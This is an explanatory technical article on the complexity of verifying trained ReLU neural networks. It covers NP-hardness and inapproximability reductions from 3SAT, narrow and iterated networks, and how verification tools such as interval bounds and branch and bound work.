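# Rigorous answers about trained neural networks when approximate performance is enough

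## The question and what may be approximate

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights. In a trained network the weights are fixed, and anyone who has the file can read them. Yet there is no known fast way to answer some simple questions about the network, such as whether its output ever exceeds a given limit, or which handful of neurons would reproduce its behaviour alone. Exact answers can require an enormous amount of computation, at least for the worst networks.

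A network can be useful without being perfect, so one option is to prove a looser statement about it. Such a statement can still be rigorous. For example, "the output never exceeds the limit by more than 0.05" is as much a theorem as "the output never exceeds the limit". Whether the looser theorem is easier to prove depends heavily on which part of the question we loosen.

### A network small enough to check by hand

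Most of the theorems concern networks built on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max\{0, z\}$. Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and an output neuron that only adds:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

For the input (1, 0), the hidden neurons give 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For (1, 1), they give 2 and 1, and the output is 0. For (0, 0), the hidden neurons and the output are all 0. On binary inputs, the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

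Suppose the inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, and ask whether $y$ always stays at or below 1. This is a threshold question, a yes-or-no question about whether some measure of the network's behaviour (here its largest output) reaches a given value. Proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set is called verification. Running the network on a million sample points would not prove the bound, because infinitely many points would remain unchecked. We can prove it by splitting into cases. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$. If $s$ is at most 1, the second neuron is off and $y = s$. If $s$ is larger, both neurons are on and $y = 2 - s$. Neither expression exceeds 1 in its range.

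Two cases were enough because only one neuron switched. A network with 100 ReLUs can have up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Within any single pattern the network is linear, so linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find the largest output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if the network had no nonlinearity, one linear program would answer the whole question.

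A network with 100 binary inputs has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, and a machine that evaluated a billion of them per second would need some 40 trillion years to get through them all. A network with 100 neurons also has $2^{100}$ subsets of neurons. Someone who already knew that ten neurons suffice to match the network would still face $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ candidate sets. The same machine could test all of these on one input in about five hours, but testing them on every possible input would take far longer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls the requirement local if the subset must match the network on a finite set of known inputs, and global if it must match on every possible input.

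A problem can still be easy when it has a huge number of candidates. Without ReLUs, the output of a network with 100 binary inputs is a weighted sum. Setting every input with a positive weight to 1 and the others to 0 maximizes that sum, so 100 comparisons replace $2^{100}$ evaluations. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) makes the same observation about the networks it studies, where without the ReLU one could multiply out the weights and look for a positive entry. With the ReLUs back, the weights still determine every answer, but the question is whether there is a shortcut to finding it.

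### P, NP and their relatives

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the instance. Worst-case analysis measures an algorithm by the instance of each size that takes it longest. In this field, "fast" means only that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the instance size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some fast algorithm solves.

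NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples, since a solution may take ages to find but only a moment to confirm. The question "Does any binary input push the output above the limit?" is in NP because we can check a yes-answer by running the network on one offending input.

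The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for questions whose no-answers have evidence that can be checked quickly, such as "Does the output stay within the limit for every input?" An input that pushes the output over the limit proves a no, but no kind of short proof is known to exist for every yes. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as finding how many of the $2^{100}$ inputs make the output exceed the limit. The exact count also answers both yes-or-no versions, so counting is at least as hard as either.

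Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and most researchers suspect not, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Some problems known to be in NP are later shown to be in P. MIT Technology Review recalls that testing whether a number is prime was known to be in NP from the mid-1970s, but that three computer scientists showed it was in P only in 2002. The general question remains open even after the release of many machine-generated mathematical results in October 2026. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and neighbouring blog posts, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) went through hundreds of results that OpenAI had released and noted that they did not include a proof of P ≠ NP.

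Nobody knows how to prove that an NP problem lacks a fast algorithm, so theorists compare problems instead. A reduction is a fast translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so a fast method for the second would also give one for the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. coNP-complete is defined the same way for coNP. Hardness proofs usually start from 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables (or their negations) with "or".

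Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a short reduction from 3SAT to ReLU networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLUs. Three of them correspond to the clause's three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Each computes $\text{ReLU}(\ell - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\ell$ is $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one, and has output weight 2/3. A true literal therefore adds 1/3 to the network's output and a false one adds nothing. The fourth ReLU subtracts the surplus when a clause has two or three true literals, so every satisfied clause contributes exactly 1/3 and every unsatisfied clause contributes 0.

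Inputs need not be 0 or 1, of course, and a value such as 0.4 might conceivably cheat. Soltanalian proves that it cannot: rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. For a formula with $m$ clauses, of which even the best assignment leaves $u$ unsatisfied, the largest output is therefore exactly

$$\max_x g(x) = \frac{m - u}{3}.$$

The output reaches $m/3$ if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A fast algorithm for this threshold question would therefore solve 3SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

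### What a hardness theorem rules out

Unless P = NP, an NP-hardness theorem means that no polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly for every network, though one may still succeed on a particular network. The three-neuron example above was easy, and the hard networks in the reduction were constructed from logical formulas, not trained. Soltanalian explicitly says that the theorem is not a claim about typical trained networks.

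Verification can also be easy for restricted families of networks. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that for shallow ReLU networks the work grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, provided everything else about the problem, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. The boundaries at which neurons switch on divide the input space into regions, and a linear program checks each one. With two inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, the boundaries are 100 straight lines, which divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. But the number of regions grows steeply as inputs are added, so the result is little help for networks that process images.

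NP-hardness also does not mean that an algorithm must try every possibility. The exponential time hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, says roughly that 3SAT requires exponential time. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis. The hypothesis's two proposers and a prominent sceptic are helping to organise an independent review. Aaronson gives the running time of the claimed OpenAI algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ for $n$ variables, which is less than exponential but more than any polynomial. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the algorithm also counts satisfying assignments exactly, so the claim applies to counting problems too. Even if it survives review, the NP-hardness theorems will still hold, because they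 concern only polynomial time.

How much weight to give the worst case is a matter of judgement. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that little is known about the structure of real networks. They also take the mixed record of existing circuit-finding methods as a sign that the problems are hard in practice. That evidence is indirect, since a crude method can fail on an easy instance. They write that intractability "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", and they recommend relaxing the questions.

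### Gaps, and five ways to be approximately right

An additive approximation is within a fixed distance of the true value, and a multiplicative approximation is within a fixed factor of it. To show that even approximating a quantity is hard, theorists use a gap, which is a promise that the quantity is either at most one value or at least a clearly larger one. If deciding which case holds is NP-hard, then so is computing any estimate accurate enough to decide it.

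Soltanalian's construction gives an example of a problem that is hard even to approximate. A 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3SAT formulas in which some assignment satisfies all clauses from those in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths. For a formula with 600 clauses, the largest output of the corresponding network is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. A method that always came within 9 of the true maximum would report at least 191 in the first case and at most 189 in the second, so it would distinguish them. A method that always found an input achieving more than 90 percent of the maximum would also distinguish them. Such problems are called inapproximable, but only for a stated standard of approximation. This gap does not rule out a method that comes within 50 of the maximum on the same network.

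In that example, the bound on the output is approximate. An engineer wants proof that the output never exceeds 1 but accepts proof that it never exceeds 1.05. Four other things may be approximate, and they are easy to confuse.

We can allow the property to fail on a small share of inputs. A spam filter that misjudges one message in a thousand is still good. But a small share can include a huge number of inputs, and an adversary needs to find only one on which the network fails. If the network takes 100 binary variables, a failure rate of one in a million leaves about $10^{24}$ such inputs.

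When the answer is an object, such as a set of neurons, its size may be approximate. Suppose the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour has 10 members. An additive approximation might return a set of 12, and a factor-of-two approximation might return a set of 20. Either set must still reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Adolfi and colleagues study this kind of approximation and list approximation of the network's output as a direction for future work.

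The procedure itself may err. An algorithm that makes random choices might give a wrong verdict one time in three, but running it 101 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error rate to less than one in 200. The chance of error comes from the algorithm's random choices, so a correct verdict that the output never exceeds the limit holds for every input. Adolfi and colleagues also consider algorithms that are always right but only usually fast, and algorithms that give wrong answers on a small number of problem instances.

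Finally, the answer may be true of a nearby network rather than the one being studied. For example, a network might output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and changing one weight might make it output 0 everywhere. The answer "always 0" would then be true of the changed network but not the original.

Czumaj and Sohler combine three of these. They call a network far from always outputting 0 if changing a small fraction of its weights cannot make it output 0 on nearly all inputs. Their randomised test must usually accept networks that always output 0 and usually reject those that are far from it, and it may accept or reject any others. Deciding exactly whether a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, but for networks with one hidden layer, the test reads a number of weights that does not grow with the network. They also construct networks that this test identifies as far from always outputting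 0, although someone trying random inputs would need exponentially many to see a nonzero output.

Soltanalian also moves to a nearby network, but this doesn't help. Random noise shifts every weight slightly, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, and the verifier must then answer exactly about the noisy network. No verifier can do this in polynomial expected time for every starting network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. By contrast, Czumaj and Sohler let the test overlook any defect that a few well-chosen changes would repair. A loosening that helps in one sense can therefore be useless in another. The next section is about errors in the output value.

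## Why worst-case questions stay hard when the output may be off

In the worst case, verification stays hard even if the answer about a network's output may be off by a fixed amount. The proof fits on a page and is easier to follow after seeing why the exact question is hard.

### The exact question

In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built a verifier called Reluplex, gave a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They worked with reachability, the yes-or-no problem of whether some input that meets given linear constraints produces an output that meets its own linear constraints. In practice the output constraints usually describe a failure. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) revised the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple constraints. They also remark that practical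 networks easily meet the conditions for hardness.

With binary inputs, an offending input is short evidence for a yes-answer, but the inputs here are real numbers, which may have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange avoid this by using a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the evidence. Linear programming then either finds an offending input that fits the list or shows that none exists. Wurm (2026) remarks in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that researchers have been re-proving versions of this argument for a decade. All of them follow from a 1985 theorem by Sontag about formulas built from the addition of real numbers.

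Engineers usually want the opposite answer, a guarantee that no permitted input causes a failure. Deciding whether that guarantee holds is coNP-complete. Wurm puts several other questions in the same class: whether two ReLU networks compute the same function, whether an output never falls when a given input rises, and whether a decision about a person would have been the same if a protected attribute had been different.

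### A formula turned into a network

Soltanalian's reduction turns a formula into a network whose largest output depends on how many clauses an assignment can satisfy. A similar reduction shows exactly what happens when inputs are not 0 or 1, and how much output error can be allowed while the question stays hard.

Start with a 3SAT formula in which each clause has three different variables. As in Soltanalian's network, each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and each literal $\ell$ is $x_i$ or $1 - x_i$. The new network computes

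$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \text{ReLU}(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3) \; + \; \sum_i \big(x_i - \text{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big).$$

The clause terms penalise unsatisfied clauses. On binary inputs, a clause adds 0 if at least one of its literals is true and 1 if none are. The variable terms penalise inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The term for $x_i$ is $x_i$ when $x_i$ is at most 1/2, and $x_i - 2x_i + 1 = 1 - x_i$ when it is larger. Either way, the term is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, which we call the rounding distance $r_i$.

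No term is negative, so $f$ is never below 0. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment makes every term 0, so the minimum of $f$ is 0.

Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable, and take any input $x$ at all. Round each $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The result is an assignment, so it violates some clause, say one with variables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. All three literals are 0 after rounding. Before rounding, each differed from 0 by exactly the rounding cost of its variable, so the three literals added up to $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$. The clause term is therefore at least $1 - (r_1 + r_2 + r_3)$. The variable terms for the same three variables add $r_1 + r_2 + r_3$, and the two amounts sum to at least 1. Every other term is 0 or more, so

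$$f(x) \geq 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } [0,1]^n.$$

The three variables in a clause must be different because the variable terms count each variable's rounding penalty only once. The clauses "$x$ or $x$ or $x$" and "not $x$ or not $x$ or not $x$" cannot both be satisfied, but at $x = 1/3$ both clause terms are 0 and the rounding penalty is only 1/3, so $f$ drops to 1/3.

Take two clauses, "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$". Some values of $f$ are:

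| Input | "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" | "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$" | Rounding cost | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Moving from (0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1, 0) lowers the clause term by 0.3 but raises the rounding term by 0.3, so the total stays the same. The input (0.9, 0, 0) has a lower total only because it rounds to a satisfying assignment.

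An unsatisfiable formula of this type needs at least eight clauses. One example consists of the eight clauses on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in which each variable is either negated or not. Every assignment violates exactly one of these clauses, so $f$ is 1 at every corner of the cube. It is also 1 at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all eight clause terms are 0 but the rounding term is 1.

If a method estimates the minimum of $f$ with an error below 1/2, its estimate is below 1/2 when the formula is satisfiable and above 1/2 when it is not. A fast method of this kind would solve 3SAT quickly, so even the approximate problem is NP-hard.

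### How large the tolerance is

Multiplying $f$ by 1,000 would raise the tolerance from 1/2 to 500, but it would also multiply the range of outputs by 1,000, so it is fairer to compare the tolerance with that range. When every input is 1/2, the clause terms are 0 and $f$ is $n/2$. For a satisfiable formula with 100 variables, $f$ therefore runs from 0 to at least 50, and an error of 1/2 is at most 1 percent of the range. The theorem does not settle whether a fast method could come within 3 percent of the range.

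An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that satisfies all but one of its clauses, so to rule out coarser estimates, we need formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable. MAX-3SAT is the problem of finding the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. By the sharp form of Håstad's theorem, for every constant $\eta > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8 + \eta$ of the clauses. This is stronger than the nine-tenths version used for Soltanalian's network.

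Using this gap requires one change to the network $f$. Setting every input to 1/3 makes all clause terms 0, because the three literals in a clause are each at least 1/3 and so add up to at least 1. The rounding terms then add up to $n/3$, so the minimum is at most $n/3$, no matter how many clauses every assignment violates. Multiplying each variable's rounding term by the number of clauses that contain the variable fixes this. Each clause then has its own copy of its three variables' rounding terms, so the argument above applies to each violated clause separately. The smallest output is now exactly the number of clauses that the best assignment leaves unsatisfied. With $m$ clauses, the largest output is $3m/2$, when every input is 1/2.

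For a formula with 800 clauses, the outputs reach 1,200. The minimum is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and nearly 100 if it is far from satisfiable, so it is NP-hard to estimate the minimum with an error clearly below 50. An error of 50 is about 4 percent of the output range, and this percentage no longer shrinks as the formula grows.

This network cannot show that estimating the minimum is hard when an error of 50 is allowed. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so some assignment leaves at most 100 of the 800 clauses unsatisfied. The minimum therefore lies between 0 and 100, and an answer of 50 is within 50 of it whatever the network computes.

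A second hidden layer gives a much stronger result without Håstad's theorem. Go back to the original $f$ and feed it into one more ReLU:

$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2f(x)).$$

If the formula is unsatisfiable, $f$ is at least 1 everywhere, so $h$ is 0 everywhere. If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum of $h$ is 1. Estimating the maximum of networks of this kind with any error below 1/2 is therefore NP-hard, even though their outputs always lie between 0 and 1. An error of exactly 1/2 is again trivial to achieve, because we can always answer 1/2.

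### Robustness, steepness and range

Engineers would also like to estimate three quantities besides the largest output. The smallest adversarial change is the smallest change to a given input that alters the network's decision. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in input within a region, so it measures how steep the network is there. The output range is the interval between the smallest and largest outputs. Weng and colleagues proved an inapproximability theorem for adversarial changes in 2018, Jordan and Dimakis for the local Lipschitz constant in 2020, and Wang and colleagues for the output range in 2022, in a paper on interval universal approximation. The versions of these theorems below follow from the networks in this section and assume only that P ≠ NP.

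Wurm's variant of the formula network has two hidden layers and suits adversarial changes because it works for all real inputs, including those outside the range from 0 to 1. On binary inputs, it outputs the number of satisfied clauses. On any other input, it outputs at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. When every input is 1/2, it outputs 0.

Suppose this network raises an alarm when its output exceeds $m - 1/2$, and its input starts with every coordinate at 1/2. If the formula is satisfiable, changing each coordinate by 1/2 can produce a satisfying assignment and set off the alarm. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds $m - 1$, so no change of any size can set off the alarm.

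The problem stays hard when the infinite distance is made finite. We can do this by adding an input, initially 0, that sets off the alarm by itself once it is somewhat above 1,000. If we measure a change by the largest amount that any coordinate moves, the smallest adversarial change is now either at most 1/2 or more than 1,000, and telling which is NP-hard. No fast method can therefore estimate it to within a factor of 2,000. The same argument works with a million or any larger number in place of 1,000, so no fast method can guarantee any constant factor.

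A similar argument works for the Lipschitz constant of $h$. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $h$ is 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, $h$ rises from 0 at the centre of the cube to 1 at a corner, where each coordinate has moved by 1/2, so the constant is at least 2. Using $1000h(x) + x_1$ instead avoids comparing with zero, because its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1,999 if it is satisfiable.

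The same construction applies to computing the output range. The range of $h$ is either the single point 0 or the whole interval from 0 to 1, so a method that reports each end with an error below 1/2 would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

These factors can be so large because the person who builds the network chooses the weights. Writing down the weight 1,000 takes four digits, and a million takes only three more. If the network's weights were limited, the same trick would give a smaller factor.

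### Networks four neurons wide

The networks so far have at least one neuron for every variable, but verification is also NP-complete for narrower networks. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove this for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and width 4, meaning four neurons in each hidden layer. These networks are very deep, with a number of layers that grows roughly as the number of clauses times the number of variables.

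The construction has to fit a whole assignment into one number, so it writes true as 1 and false as 3 and uses these as base-4 digits after the point. The assignment "true, false" becomes $1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16$. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a continuous function can output the leading digit by rising from 1 to 3 between 1/2 and 3/4. Binary digits would not work because the leading digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions.

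The network then reads the leading digit, multiplies by 4 to move the others forward, and puts the used digit at the end, so a full pass restores the original number. For each clause, it sets a flag to 3/4, makes one pass through the digits, and clears the flag if it finds a true literal. Suppose the clauses are "$y_1$ or not $y_2$" and "not $y_1$ or $y_2$", with two literals each for brevity. On the input 7/16, the network clears only the flag for "$y_1$ or not $y_2$" and outputs 3/4. On 5/16, which stands for "true, true", it clears both flags and outputs 0. A further group of layers converts this output into the number of unsatisfied clauses.

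Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not represent any assignment, and the network must not output 0 on any of them. Bournez and colleagues filter them out by applying a map once per variable. The map sends $x$ to $4x - 1$ if its leading base-4 digit is 1, to $4x - 3$ if it is 3, and to 1 otherwise. With two variables, 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, whereas 0.6 goes to 1 and stays there. After $n$ rounds, only the $2^n$ valid codes have reached 0.

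This map has jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network has to replace them with steep ramps. The ramps let through some inputs that are not valid codes, but these all lie extremely close to shorter codes, such as 1/4. Another part of the network extends the shorter codes to full length by filling in 1s. The final output is the number of unsatisfied clauses plus the value from the filter. Its minimum is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 if it is not.

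The ramps must be very steep because the later layers can magnify a small error exponentially. For a formula with 10 clauses and 5 variables, the published choice gives each ramp a width of $4^{-222}$ and a slope of about $4.5 \times 10^{133}$. The largest number a standard 32-bit floating-point format can hold is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The theorem still holds, since it assumes exact arithmetic and such a weight takes only a few hundred bits to write down, but such a network won't arise in practice. Limited precision does not make verification easy in general, however. Wurm cites a theorem by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete for networks evaluated in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic and specifications about individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP.

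Worst-case questions about the narrow networks also stay hard when the output may be off. Bournez and colleagues add one more ReLU so that the largest output is either 0 or 1/4, which makes it coNP-complete to decide whether the output always stays within 1/8 of zero. They also carry over the MAX-3SAT gap by giving the filter more weight. The resulting width-4 network has a minimum of either 0 or at least about $m/8$, and it is NP-hard to tell which.

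The problem is easy for networks of width 1 because their output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, and with $L$ hidden layers they have at most $2L + 2$ straight pieces, which a fast algorithm can list. For widths 2 and 3, the problem remains open when the inputs can be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the input must be a valid code, the problem is NP-complete at width 3.

### When the network runs repeatedly

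A controller for a vehicle or machine acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a simplified form of this in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, where a width-4 network takes its four outputs as its next four inputs. They ask whether some starting point in a given box leads to a target region within $T$ steps.

The difficulty depends on how $T$ is written. If $T$ is in unary, as a row of $T$ marks, the problem is NP-complete. A million steps then take a million marks, so simulating them all is still fast relative to the length of the input. If $T$ is in binary, a million takes only 20 digits, and the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking a yes-answer may take exponential time, and its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P = NP. If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem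 is undecidable, which means no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

The proof builds a network that simulates any given Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the network's four values hold the machine's tape, again in base-4 digits 1 and 3, along with its current state. The third is working space, and the fourth records errors. For example, if the starting point has the value 1/8 where the left half of the tape should be, the leading base-4 digit is 0, which is invalid. The error value then rises to 1/2 at the first step and never falls. The target region requires an error of 0, so this starting point cannot produce a false yes.

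Each shift of the tape multiplies a value and any error in it by 4, so after 20 shifts an error has grown by a factor of about $10^{12}$. *Iterated Narrow Networks* conjectures that networks that never amplify differences between inputs might avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases.

### Smooth activations and a promised gap

Many networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid or GELU instead of the ReLU, and exact questions about these networks can be even harder. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm cite earlier results that exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard for several activation functions, including the Gaussian and the arctangent. An ∃ℝ-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and possibly harder.

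A tolerance does help here. For a fixed distance $\delta$, the algorithm is promised that either some input produces an output within $\delta$ of the target region or every input produces one more than $2\delta$ away, and it may answer anything if neither holds. According to the paper, verification under this promise is in NP for all the common smooth activations but is NP-complete at width 6, so the tolerance lowers the problem's complexity to NP but no further.

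The hardness proof starts with a width-4 ReLU network and replaces each ReLU with two smooth neurons that approximate it, while four more neurons carry the existing values forward. If the approximation is precise enough, the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\delta/4$. An output that was within $\delta$ of the target is then within $5\delta/4$, and one that was more than $2\delta$ away is still more than $7\delta/4$ away, so a cut-off at $3\delta/2$ separates the two cases.

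This argument needs the original ReLU network to have a gap of fixed size, but the proof contains only the claim that the construction yields such a gap, not a derivation. The gap is in doubt because the error value grows only in proportion to how wrong a digit is. For example, a starting value one billionth below 1/4 is invalid, yet it produces an error of only four billionths at the first step. Later steps may magnify that error enough, but this needs to be proved. The paper's claim that it is hard to approximate the worst output of an iterated network to within a constant below 1/4 relies on the same unproved gap. By contrast, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* gives a detailed proof of the gap of 1/2 for its own single-input network.

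Both papers on narrow networks and Wurm's paper are preprints that list no acceptance by a journal or conference, so they should count as not yet peer-reviewed. The NP-completeness of ordinary ReLU verification does not depend on them, since it is supported by the papers by Katz and colleagues and by Sälzer and Lange, which both appeared in conference proceedings.

### A tolerance on the weights

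Allowing error in a network's weights can make a worst-case question harder. Wurm considers faults in the memory that stores the weights. Each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval around its stated value, and the question is whether some choice of weights and some input together cause a failure. This is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with no nonlinearity, which are easy to verify when the weights are exact. It remains ∃ℝ-complete when the intervals are narrow and shrink as the network grows.

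A network multiplies its weights by the values that pass through it, so when the weights are known, the equations are linear in the unknown values. When the weights are also unknown, the equations contain products of unknowns, and linear programming no longer applies. Soltanalian's random noise does not have this effect, because the verifier has the resulting weights.

### What the proofs have in common

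Each reduction that rules out approximation builds a network from a logical formula or a Turing machine, so that the relevant quantity takes one value if the answer is yes and a clearly different value if it is no. Allowing an error smaller than half the gap between these values makes the problem no easier, because the approximate value still distinguishes yes from no. The construction can also make the gap as large as needed, so no fixed absolute tolerance is large enough for every network.

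A larger tolerance can make any particular construction fail, as happened with the answer "50" for the network with 800 clauses. Evidence on whether training ever produces networks with gaps like these comes instead from running verification tools on trained networks.

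## What verification tools prove about networks that training produced

Verification is NP-hard, yet tools often answer questions about trained networks in seconds. They start with bounds that are quick to compute but loose, and do more work only where those bounds don't give an answer.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, although it may fail to certify a true one. It is complete if it would always reach an answer given unlimited time. In practice, tools run with a time limit, so even a complete verifier sometimes returns no answer.

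### Interval bounds

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Up to $x = 0.5$, the neuron $h_2$ is off and $y = x$. Beyond that, $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. So the output always lies between 0 and 0.5.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The value that enters $h_2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5. Their difference, $y$, therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but three times as wide as the true one, because the intervals do not capture the fact that both neurons receive the same $x$. An output of −0.5 would need $x$ to be 0 in $h_1$ and 1 in $h_2$.

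The wide range already proves that $y$ is at least −0.6, but it is too wide to prove that $y$ is at least −0.1, which is also true. To prove this tighter bound, the verifier can split the input range at $x = 0.5$. On the left half, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and $h_2$ is 0, so $y$ lies between 0 and 0.5. On the right half, $h_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. Neither range goes below 0, so $y$ is at least −0.1 for every input in the range.

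The number of pieces needed to prove an upper bound on $y$ grows as the bound approaches 0.5. On the right half, the intervals still allow $y$ to reach 1. Cutting that half into pieces of width $w$ lowers the bound to $0.5 + w$. Five pieces prove that $y$ is at most 0.6, and 50 pieces prove that it is at most 0.51. No finite number of pieces proves that it is at most 0.5, although this is true. With ten inputs instead of one, cutting each into 50 pieces would give about $10^{17}$ boxes to check.

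### Linear relaxation, then branch and bound

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of the input. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the value $z$ that enters a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any slope } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

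In the example, $h_1$ is never off, so it equals $x$ exactly. For $h_2$, the upper line is $x/2$. The output is therefore at least $x - x/2 = x/2$, which is never negative, and this proves the property without a split. The upper bound on the output depends on the slope $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the output is at most $x$, and so at most 1. With $\alpha = 1$, it is at most $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$, which is exact. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, taking small steps that each improve the bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

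Lines can also be too loose when several neurons may switch. Consider

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.25)$$

on the same input range. The true minimum is −0.25, at $x = 0.5$, but the best choice of lines only shows that $y$ is at least −0.375. So linear relaxation proves that $y$ is at least −0.4 but not that it is at least −0.3.

The verifier can now split on a neuron instead of on the input. If $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.25)$ is off, then $x$ is at most 0.25, so the other neuron is off too and $y$ is 0. If it is on, it equals $x - 0.25$ exactly, so only the other neuron needs a line, and the bound improves to −0.25. Since $y$ stays above −0.3 in both cases, the proof is complete. Branch and bound repeats this step, splitting an open case and computing new bounds for each part, until no case is open or time runs out. At worst, it must check every on-off pattern of the neurons.

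Most tools also search for a counterexample, often by following the network's gradient towards a violation, because bounds that are too wide to prove a property do not show that it is false.

### How far slack in the threshold helps

The slack in a property is the distance between the threshold and the worst value the network actually reaches. In the examples above, properties with more slack needed fewer splits, and those with enough slack needed none. An engineer who can accept a looser limit may therefore get a proof in a second where the verifier would time out on the tighter one.

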